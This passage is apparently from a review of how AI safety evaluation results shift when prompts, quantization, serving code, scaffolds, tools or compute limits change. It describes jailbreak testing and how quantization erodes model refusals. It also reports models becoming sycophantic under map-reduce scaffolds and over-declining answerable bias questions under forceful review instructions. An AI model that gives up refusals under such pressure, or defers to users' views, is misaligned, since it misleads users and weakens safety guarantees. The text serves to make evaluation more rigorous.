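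Habba, Arviv and colleagues found large effects in *DOVE* even though they matched answers by meaning. Their dataset holds more than 250 million outputs from open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On one benchmark, the accuracy of one model, OLMo, ranged from 1% to 99%. Wording probably doesn't explain that whole range, because they also changed the order of the options and sometimes put the correct one first. Abbas and colleagues tested a very small model that tends to choose the first option. It scored 97.5% when the correct answer always came first and 0.5% when they reversed the order. A better scorer can't remove that effect, because the model actually chooses a different answer.

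None of the six benchmarks in *Flaw or Artifact?* tests refusals, and its argument may apply less well to them. Rewording a question about the capital of France doesn't change the answer, but rewording a request can make it more or less suspicious, and a model that responds to the difference may be behaving sensibly. Li and colleagues checked whether failures to extract answers explained their reversals. They kept only the settings in which their program extracted an answer at least 95% of the time for every model, and all six rankings on XSTest remained. The program may still have extracted the wrong answer from some replies, so this check doesn't rule out extraction errors as an explanation.

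If a safety score changes after a prompt edit, an evaluator can test Hua and colleagues' explanation before running the model again. The old and new replies are usually still on file, so a person can read a sample of those that the scorer judged differently.

### What lower precision does to refusals

A host that serves a 4-bit copy of a model has technically changed the weights, but the copy usually keeps the original's name, and customers will assume that the developer's safety results apply to it. Recent measurements roughly agree on how rounding the weights affects refusals. At 8 bits, the refusal rate seldom changes much. At 4 bits, it changes for some models but not others, and it can rise or fall. At 2 bits, it can collapse.

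*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports results for a case where the weights don't change. The KV cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so the serving software doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. It takes up a lot of memory, so hosts may store it at lower precision. The table shows how often five models refused 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

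| Model | Refused at 16 bits | Refused at 4 bits | Original refusals that became compliance at 4 bits | Refused at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 13.3% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 0.4% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 5.3% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 20.2% | 18.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 38.4% | 15.8% | 6.6% |

At 4 bits, the refusal rates hardly change, but many individual replies do. Mixtral refused 120 of the requests at 16 bits. At 4 bits, it complied with about 19 of those and refused about 22 that it had answered at 16 bits. An evaluator who compared only the two rates would see a slight improvement.

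Researchers disagree about how worrying such switches are. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* treats the share of lost refusals as the most important figure for safety. Kaya argues that a changed label on a given request is not evidence of an effect, because harmless disturbances also change many labels. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies of three small models switched between 3% and 10% of labels while the overall rates stayed about the same. The better measure depends on which claim has to stay valid. Switches that cancel out don't affect a claim about a rate, such as "the model refuses 95% of such requests", but a claim that the model refuses ten specific requests for weapon designs requires retesting all ten.

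Kaya also compared 4-bit copies of the three models with their originals in two situations. In the first, Kaya started each reply with eight compliant tokens and let the model continue. The tokens came from a copy of the same model altered so that it no longer refuses. This tests how easily a refusal can be overridden. In the second, the models answered jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal, without those starting tokens.

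- Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content after the forced start in 24.2% of cases at 4 bits, up from 18.0%. Kaya's own reading of a sample gave a larger rise of 19.4 points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 6 to 33 points. The copy showed no significant change on the jailbreaks.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreaks at 4 bits, down from 45.0%, and showed no change after the forced start. It hadn't simply become safer, because it also refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.
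- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either situation.

An evaluator who ran only one of these tests would have missed one of the two shifts. To find where the shifts came from, Kaya's main experiment first made random changes to the weights, as large as the rounding errors. These moved compliance up or down, with an average shift close to zero. When Kaya applied the actual rounding errors at half, full and double size, the shift grew roughly in proportion. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the particular rounding errors in a copy, so two 4-bit copies of the same model made with different software can behave differently.

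Hosts can't rely on a common general check, measuring how well the compressed copy predicts ordinary text, to tell them whether its safety behaviour has shifted. At half the real rounding error, Llama predicted text almost as well as the original but already complied with 5.8 points fewer jailbreaks. The format that harmed Qwen2.5-3B's predictions most did not change its behaviour after the forced start. The popular Q4_K_M format shifted neither of the two affected models. This fits Kaya's summary of an earlier audit, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), in which no Q4_K_M copy changed refusals by more than 3 points, while some other formats changed them by up to 57. Even so, Kaya found nothing that predicts which copies will shift, and recommends comparing each one with its original.

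Averages across models can hide the same unevenness. Abbas and colleagues gave the 520 harmful requests to eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. After using human labels to correct for scorer errors, they estimated that 4-bit rounding lowered the refusal rate by an average of 3.6 points. But by automatic scoring alone, the rate changed by at most 1.2 points in four of the models and fell by 18.5 points in SmolLM2-1.7B. That model was also an exception at 8 bits, where its refusal rate was about 10 points higher than at 16 bits.

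It also helps to check whether a reported loss is absolute or relative. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a medical model, Meditron-7B, lost 28.3% of its refusals of harmful medical requests at 4 bits. In absolute terms, its refusal rate fell from 10.2% at 16 bits to 7.3%. The original model was already unsafe by this measure. The five models compared refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of the requests at 16 bits, so choosing a different model would have made far more difference than choosing a different precision.

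Nearly all the models in these studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

### A check that missed the changed code

A host that rewrites its serving software will normally run benchmarks to check that nothing broke, but these can miss faults. In *SEIS*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite a small serving program to make one model, Qwen3-0.6B, run faster. The best version was more than three times as fast as the original and about as accurate on two tasks. Some of the other versions had faults that the checks in use at the time didn't detect.

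The first check used multiple-choice benchmarks. One early version matched the original's option probabilities on every question but did worse on school mathematics problems that required written answers. To score a multiple-choice question by probabilities, the software processes the prompt in a single pass and looks up how likely each option is, without writing a reply. The agents had changed the code that writes replies token by token, and the benchmark had never run that code.

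Some safety benchmarks also miss problems in generated text because they are scored from probabilities. Li and colleagues, for example, could score CrowS-Pairs only this way. If a serving update damaged the model's written replies, this kind of bias score would stay the same, while refusals, which the model has to write out, might change.

Xu and colleagues switched to tasks with written answers, but these missed faults too. One final version could never produce about 39% of the tokens in the model's list because they had been left out. Its mathematics score fell by only 1.36 points, because the problems were in English and the answers were numbers. The researchers found the omission by reading the code. A refusal test in English might also have missed it, even if users of other languages needed the missing tokens. Another version scored slightly higher than the original on mathematics but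 28.9 points lower at finding information in long inputs.

Other faults appeared only under conditions closer to real use. One version had lost the token that ends a reply. It passed a speed test that ignored this token, but in a trial on mathematics problems, all its replies ran to the length limit. Another version worked when it got the same prompt repeatedly but could freeze when the requests varied. None of these checks measured safety. To find out whether a refusal result still holds after a serving update, an evaluator would have to rerun the refusal test with full written replies, long inputs and every language that the original result covered.

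## Judging a change in the scaffold

Most of the tests described so far send a model one prompt and score one reply. A scaffold can turn the same request into several model calls, and its code determines what text goes into each. Editing that code may change the information the model has to work from, even though the user's request and the model stay the same.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* is the most useful study for judging a scaffold change. In it, Gringras found that the same scaffold raised one model's scores and lowered another's. Gringras registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data, but added the sycophancy questions and one of the models later. The October 2026 revision covers 60,112 scored answers from six models, in the versions available in February 2026. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice: BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) and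 a sycophancy set, in which users first describe their own views. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones.

Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, in this case a calculator, a scratchpad and a search within the prompt.
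- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer, which the model may then revise once.
- Map-reduce uses one call to split the question into sub-questions, separate calls to answer them (the workers) and a last call to combine the answers (the reducer).

Over all benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce.

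### How map-reduce lost the answer options

In an invented BBQ-style question, a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old were both at the library, and the model has to say who needed help with the computer. The options are the younger person, the older person and "not enough information", which is correct. Under map-reduce, a worker might receive only the sub-question "Which of the two is more likely to need help with a computer?" Without the third option, the worker will probably name the older person. The reducer gets the original question with all its options, but it also gets the worker's answer, which seems to answer the question.

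Gringras recorded the text of every call map-reduce made in 150 test runs. Half of the original questions included answer options, but the options appeared in only 8 of the 423 prompts sent to workers. In the main experiment, map-reduce lowered the models' average score on TruthfulQA from 83.5% to 64.2%. On BBQ questions with too little information to answer, DeepSeek V3.2 chose the stereotyped answer 28.9% of the time, up from 2.7% with direct calls.

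To test whether the missing options caused the losses, Gringras ran map-reduce again on 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ questions. This time every worker prompt included the options and an instruction to consider them. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were safe.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
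| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered almost the whole loss for Opus, 40% of it for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Missing options therefore explain much of the loss for most of these models, though the exact share is unclear because the new instruction may also have helped. Longer reasoning is unlikely to be the cause. When Gringras told five models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores on a similar set of 200 questions changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered the same models' scores on those questions by 5.5 to 30 points.

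Two scaffolds with the same name can also differ in what they pass on. Gringras built another map-reduce chain with LangChain, a software library for agents, and its workers also saw the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with that chain and 28 points with the main study's version. An evaluator who hears only that a product "now uses map-reduce" can therefore infer little about its safety. The evaluator can learn more by logging the text of each model call before and after the change and looking for the parts that the old result depended on. This check needs only a few test items and no scoring.

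### The same questions without options

Gringras also removed the options on purpose. Five models answered 220 questions twice, once as multiple-choice and once in their own words.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (not a safety test) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
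| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Models scored about 5 to 20 points higher on the open-ended versions of the safety benchmarks than on the multiple-choice versions. The format also changed which model looked least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% on the multiple-choice version and Opus 4.6 scored 42.1%, but on the open-ended version GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and Opus 4.6 scored 75.0%.

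Gringras warns against reading these gaps as changes in the models' behaviour. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and compared them with a key, while a judge model graded the open-ended ones, so some of the difference may come from the grading. The fall in MMLU scores suggests that the judge was not lenient on every benchmark, but it could still have been lenient on sycophancy, because it followed different instructions for each one. A language model that checked 30 of the open-ended BBQ grades found none too generous, but no person regraded the answers blind. The safest conclusion is that a laboratory can't compare a multiple-choice score with an open-ended one, whatever the reason for the gap.

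The format experiment included a scaffold that gave three workers the full question and then combined their answers. The scaffold made almost no difference overall. The models gave 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100 on the multiple-choice versions both with and without it, and 837 against 843 on the open-ended versions. Splitting work among several calls seems to do little harm on these benchmarks as long as each call contains the whole question.

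Anyone who cites the study should check which version the figures come from. In an earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras put the format gap on BBQ at 16.2 points, more than three times the October figure. The post also concluded that the scaffold effect "was actually a format finding", whereas the revision treats the format as a plausible cause of part of it. The post reported that Gemini resisted sycophancy in 6.0% of cases, but an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered all 2,000 sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro, and the switch had gone unnoticed. The revision leaves those answers out, which alone is enough to raise the average for direct calls from 29.2% to 33.8%.

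### What the averages conceal

Before collecting data, Gringras set an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points, so smaller average differences would count as unimportant. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both stayed within this margin. But when Gringras compared each scaffold with direct calls on each benchmark separately, only 4 of the 12 comparisons did. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the overall scores of GPT-5.2 and Mistral by 3.9 points each and raised Llama 4's by 3.8. The ReAct result is also weak evidence about agents that browse the web or run code, because the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs, and none of the tools reached outside the prompt.

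The sycophancy results are the most extreme case. On average, map-reduce raised the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion by 0.4 points, which looks like no effect.

| Model | Resisted, direct | Resisted, map-reduce | Change (points) | Questions where a sub-question mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 | 50.4% |
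| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 | 58.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 | 26.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 | 25.8% |

The last column may help explain why the models moved in different directions. Each question begins with a description of the user, and the model writes the sub-questions that go to the workers. The workers face pressure to agree with the user only if the model copies that description into the sub-questions, because otherwise they have no information about what the user would like to hear. Llama 4 resisted that pressure in 35.8% of the cases where its sub-questions left out the user's politics, values and opinions, and in 12.4% of the others. For Opus, the figures were 46.0% and 18.7%.

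Gringras found this pattern after the fact, in only five models, and the questions that lead a model to mention politics may be harder to begin with. The reducer also sees the full description in every case. So this is a hypothesis, but an evaluator can check it by reading the sub-questions. Unreadable answers account for some of Opus's decline on the multiple-choice benchmarks as a whole. The harness couldn't extract a choice from 5.7% of Opus's map-reduce answers and 0.3% of its direct answers, and counted these as unsafe. Excluding them reduces Opus's loss from 14.7 to 10.7 points.

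An average can also combine questions on which the scaffold has opposite effects. With the multi-agent scaffold, the models correctly chose "unknown" slightly more often on BBQ questions that lacked the information to answer (98.6%, up from 96.8%). But on questions where the passage gave the answer, their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic was instructed to look for biased and unsafe replies, which probably made the models less likely to name anyone.

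A further experiment supports that reading. Gringras ran 300 BBQ questions through chains of four calls that differed only in how forcefully the instructions told the model to review its answer for bias. The mildest chain changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The most forceful one lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The models answered that they couldn't tell in 31.6% of the cases where the passage gave the answer, up from 9.4% with direct calls. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models, by up to 18.7 points. These results are descriptive because Gringras didn't run the statistical tests planned for them. Even so, a developer who only rewrites a scaffold's instructions shouldn't assume that the old safety scores still apply.

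Gringras discloses an unusual conflict of interest, in that Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was also one of the models tested. Without Opus 4.6, the average loss under map-reduce falls from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on that model.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, shows how hard such changes can be to notice in a commercial product. In March and April, users complained that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API did not have these problems.

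| Change | In effect, 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

In the first change, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic knew from internal tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. It explained the change inside the product and later made the setting more visible, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change after customers said they would rather have better results and choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

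The second change contained a coding mistake. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper, but it kept deleting earlier reasoning at every later turn of that session. The model carried on with the task without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

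This fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, which a short test never produces. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning also hid the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the versions customers had. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

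The third change added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks, and none of the evaluations it ran showed a decline. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is the only effect size Anthropic reports for any of the changes.

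The changes started at different times and affected different groups of users, so together they looked like a vague, patchy decline. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the public version.

All of this concerns coding quality. Anthropic reports no safety results, and a 3% drop in coding doesn't show whether the agent also became less careful. But a safety evaluation could easily have missed the same fault. Suppose an agent in the disk-space test described earlier reads the note about the backups, decides to leave that folder alone, and then waits while the user goes to lunch. After the break, the note is still in its history, but the agent's decision and the reasons for it are gone.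 A test that finishes in ten minutes can't show whether the agent will still leave the folder alone after the break.

### When the setup moves a score by 30 points

The well-known benchmark ARC-AGI-3 discarded reasoning by design, with a much larger measured effect than the fault in Claude Code that deleted it by accident. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with human players. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the benchmark's standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, so the choice of setup also determines which model comes first.

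OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the mechanism for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After each move in a game, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every turn, and in long games it could no longer see its early moves. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and received a summary of older material. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

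OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since measured a similar gap. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. The effect of reasoning effort also depended on the harness. Going from high to medium effort, the same change Anthropic made in Claude Code, lowered the score from 54.8% to 38.6% with the standard harness, but only from 99.9% to 98.4% with the adapted one. Part of this difference arises because scores near 100% have little room to vary. Even so, an evaluator who measured the effect with one harness and assumed it held for the other would have been badly wrong.

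The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that ARC Prize answered OpenAI's criticism by saying that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both sides have a reasonable case, because a common minimal setup suits a comparison of models, while a claim about what a product can do should be tested in the setup that the product uses. The choice of setup also matters in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a laboratory that measures a model's hacking skill in a scaffold that discards reasoning may conclude that the model is harmless when the versions customers use are not.

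ARC Prize now publishes both scores and says that it will label them. But the table in its *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in a single ARC-AGI-3 column, without mentioning the harness. The first score comes from the standard setup and the second from the adapted setup. A reader who subtracts them will credit the new model with a gain of 92 points, when the gain on the standard setup was about 55. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, understates the model's contribution, since a 55-point gain is still very large.

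### When the setup hardly matters

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, found much smaller differences in February 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Critics had suggested that METR's simple, general scaffolds held the models back and that commercial ones would do much better. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and compared the results with those from its own scaffolds.

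Neither commercial scaffold was clearly better than the METR scaffold it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat METR's version of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe, a METR scaffold in which several copies of the model propose and rate each action, in only 14.5%. METR also checked whether the token limit had held Claude Code back, but raising it from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

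Unlike Gringras, METR didn't set an equivalence margin in advance, so its finding of no significant difference doesn't show that the two scaffolds are equivalent. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5 instead of the version trained for Codex. It doubts that the specialised version would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would matter to a safety argument that relies on the figure. The result also may not carry over to other tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher on a programming benchmark with Claude Code than with a standard scaffold.

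METR's explanation is that companies built these products for conversation with a user, while its tasks run without one. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a plan after discovering it was poor. Features that help a programmer who checks in regularly may not help an agent that works alone, or may hinder it.

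The contrast with ARC-AGI-3 probably has more to do with what each scaffold withholds from the model. All four scaffolds in METR's comparison let the model act, see the result and continue. They differ mainly in what they add, such as to-do lists, helper agents or a vote on the next step. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness withheld the model's own earlier reasoning, and map-reduce withheld the answer options. The task probably matters too, because a programming agent that has lost its earlier reasoning can reread the files it wrote, while a player in an unfamiliar game has only its notes and the moves still on record.

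This explanation helps evaluators decide which scaffold changes to examine first, but it doesn't cover every case. Gringras's critic left the question and its options intact, yet it lowered accuracy on answerable BBQ questions by 17 points. The brevity line in Claude Code also removed nothing from the model's input. So when a developer changes a scaffold, an evaluator has to look for new instructions as well as missing information, and then rerun the safety tests on the model the product uses.

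## Judging a change in tools or the computing environment

In a question-and-answer test, the evaluator knows the model's input in advance. An agent's input also depends on what its tools return, so a redesigned website or a new version of a software package can change that input partway through a task. Limits on memory and time can determine whether the agent finishes the task.

### Six faults in a simulated emergency department

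*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) describes a safety test for agents in emergency medicine. The agent works in a simulated emergency department with 24 tools for tasks such as searching patient records, ordering treatment and arranging transfers. The test has 195 tasks and 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, of which 515 are safety-critical. For example, an agent that has reason to suspect a tear in the aorta must not order a blood thinner. The score for each attempt is the share of criteria it meets, but missing a single safety-critical criterion reduces it to zero. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

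Under such a strict rule, a small fault in a tool can turn a good attempt into a zero. Dent had already circulated results from version 7 before learning of six faults in the harness:

- The scoring program dropped some details when it read the agent's tool calls, which made some safety-critical criteria impossible to meet.
- The tool descriptions that the agent saw did not match the ones the server used to check its calls, so the server rejected reasonable calls.
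- Some patient records lacked links that the criteria required.
- In some tasks, the harness added the same policy text to the prompt twice, which pushed clinical information out of the available space.
- When the full medical knowledge base was unavailable, the software loaded five conditions instead of 370 and gave no warning.
- The transfer tool marked a transfer as complete before it had recorded the receiving hospital's confirmation.

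Version 8 fixed all six, and the scores moved in opposite directions.

| Model | Average score, version 7 | Average score, version 8 | Attempts passed, version 7 | Attempts passed, version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.730 | 0.634 | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.264 | 0.546 | 4.6% | 12.6% |

Claude leads on both measures in both versions, although Dent describes the change as a reordering of which model looks stronger. The fixes shrank Claude's lead on the average score from 0.466 to 0.088. A hospital that had rejected GPT-5.4 because of the version 7 results would have relied on a gap that mostly disappeared.

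Dent's explanation is that GPT-5.4 follows the parameter names in a tool's description literally, while Claude adapts its next call to the error message. Faulty tools would therefore hurt GPT-5.4's results more. The stored attempts offer some support for this. When Dent rescored the version 7 attempts with the version 8 scoring program, 602 of the 611 verdicts that changed went from "met" to "not met". The new program was almost always stricter, which may help explain Claude's decline but can't explain GPT-5.4's rise. That rise probably came from the fixes to the tools, records and prompts. Dent made all six fixes together without testing them separately, so nobody knows how much each one contributed.

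The rescoring also suggests that the details dropped by the first fault mostly led to agents getting credit they had not earned. If the fault had mainly made criteria impossible to meet, correcting it would have changed many verdicts from "not met" to "met".

Version 8 has a known fault of its own that stops the simulator from carrying out correctly written orders for blood products. Its tools also respond instantly and never time out, so Dent treats the results as an upper bound on what the agents could do with ideal infrastructure. In a real hospital, an agent that gets no reply might send the same order again. HealthCraft's tools would accept the duplicate, but none of the tasks test for this.

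### When a tool changes or disappears

The largest reported effect of losing tools comes from a test of college-level materials science problems. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74% with tools and 38% without them. Some loss is plausible because most of the problems end in a calculation that a short program could do.

But the benchmark's own results cast doubt on a loss of 36 points. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) gave a Python tool to five models that do not reason at length before answering, and their scores changed by between −0.1 and +2.7 points. The paper describes no such tool for reasoning models such as o4-mini, which still answered 71.2% of the text-only questions correctly. Something else may have changed along with the tools in the later experiment. An evaluator whose agent loses a tool can't use these studies to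 estimate the effect, since the measured effects range from almost nothing to half the score.

Online tools often disappear one at a time. The 2023 benchmark ToolBench tests agents on a large collection of public online services. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, found that only 44.4% of calls to those services still worked. All four methods they reran scored lower than originally published. To check whether dead services could cause such a decline, they disabled up to half of the working tools, and scores dropped considerably.

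Their replacement answers each call from a store of about 165,000 earlier responses. If the store has no match, the system calls the real service, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo imitates the service from its documentation. Some answers therefore now depend on a hosted model that its provider can change or withdraw. Researchers still use this benchmark, for example in *ParaTool* (2026).

Many changes to a tool do no harm. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) studies how stored instructions for agents go out of date. It lists eight kinds of change, including new web addresses, new data formats and new login methods, and argues that a change matters only if it breaks an assumption the instructions rely on.

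In a safety test, the scorer's assumptions matter as much as the agent's. Suppose a hospital's software supplier renames the "drug" field in an ordering tool to "medication". The agent reads the new description and behaves as before. But a scoring rule that searches the log for a blood thinner in the "drug" field will no longer find one, so it will pass every agent that orders one.

### More memory, different solutions

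*Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic that isolated the effect of computing resources. The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents solve by typing commands into a computer. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's scores didn't match the public leaderboard because the two systems enforced those amounts differently. Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system allowed a brief excess.

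Segato then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit, and kept the model, harness and tasks the same. The agent solved 6 percentage points more tasks with no limit than with the strict one, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p < 0.01). Two mechanisms contributed to this difference, at different points in the range of settings.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from the row above |
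|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | Almost 4 points higher |

Raising memory to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented spurious crashes. This made little difference to the score because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. When memory was raised further, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the rise.

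Segato attributes it to solutions that had been impossible with less memory. In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some agents start by installing several large Python packages, which works if memory is plentiful. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent starts on the problem. An agent that codes the mathematics itself, using only Python's standard library, can succeed under either limit.

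In tests of dangerous skills, it matters whether a run failed because of a spurious crash or because the solution needed more memory than the limit allowed. A spurious crash is a measurement error, and the evaluator can repeat the run. But if the solution needed more memory, a hacking test with a tight limit would miss a real ability, since an attacker could rent a larger machine.

The 6-point gap is between the two extreme settings. Moderate settings differed by just under 2 points, and on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.5 points. Segato saw an effect in the same direction in several Anthropic models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. Epoch AI also considers the environment a smaller influence than the scaffold, unless the environment is broken or lets agents cheat.

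Effects of this size are easy to confuse with chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked, with nothing else changed. An evaluator who reruns a test once after a change in memory limits therefore can't tell a 3-point effect from noise.

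Time limits can affect scores more than memory does. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on a later version of Terminal-Bench ran out of time. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in a simpler scaffold. Allowing up to 32 times as long closed most of that gap, so much of the apparent difference in ability was due to speed.

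When a time limit ends so many attempts, the score also depends on how quickly the provider's endpoint responds. Segato mentions that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though Anthropic has not measured this formally. An evaluator could get a lower score by running an unchanged test at a busier hour.

### What the Terminal-Bench audit repaired

Buchanan and colleagues also looked for faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their method combines users' reports, records of earlier attempts and AI auditors that propose repairs, which the benchmark's maintainers accept or reject. The maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks and released the result as version 2.1. When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, some agents' scores rose by as much as 12 points.

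Twelve of the 28 tasks depended on an external resource, such as a package or website, that had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight had a faulty environment, usually with too little memory or time. In 16, the instructions did not match the test, so the test could reject a correct solution. Some tasks had two kinds of fault. The table averages the pass rates that Buchanan and colleagues report for each task across all the agents.

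| Fault | Tasks | Average pass rate, 2.0 | Average pass rate, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and test disagreed | 8 | 31.0% | 57.3% |
| The same, plus a faulty environment | 4 | 17.5% | 46.5% |
| The same, plus an outside change | 4 | 37.5% | 54.6% |
| Faulty environment only | 4 | 35.8% | 40.8% |
| Outside change only | 8 | 44.8% | 40.2% |

Most of the 12-point rise came from tasks whose instructions didn't match their tests, a fault that can exist from the day of release. Attributing the whole rise to a changing environment therefore overstates the environment's effect. The eight tasks with only an outside change had slightly lower pass rates after the repair. In several of them, the maintainers changed only the reference solution, which the agents never see, so those small differences are probably noise.

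One of the eight, a document-formatting task called overfull-hbox, showed a real change. A broken build had left its test without the correct answer to compare against, so the test accepted wrong answers. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. In a safety test, this kind of fault is more dangerous than a crash because it produces false passes instead of errors.

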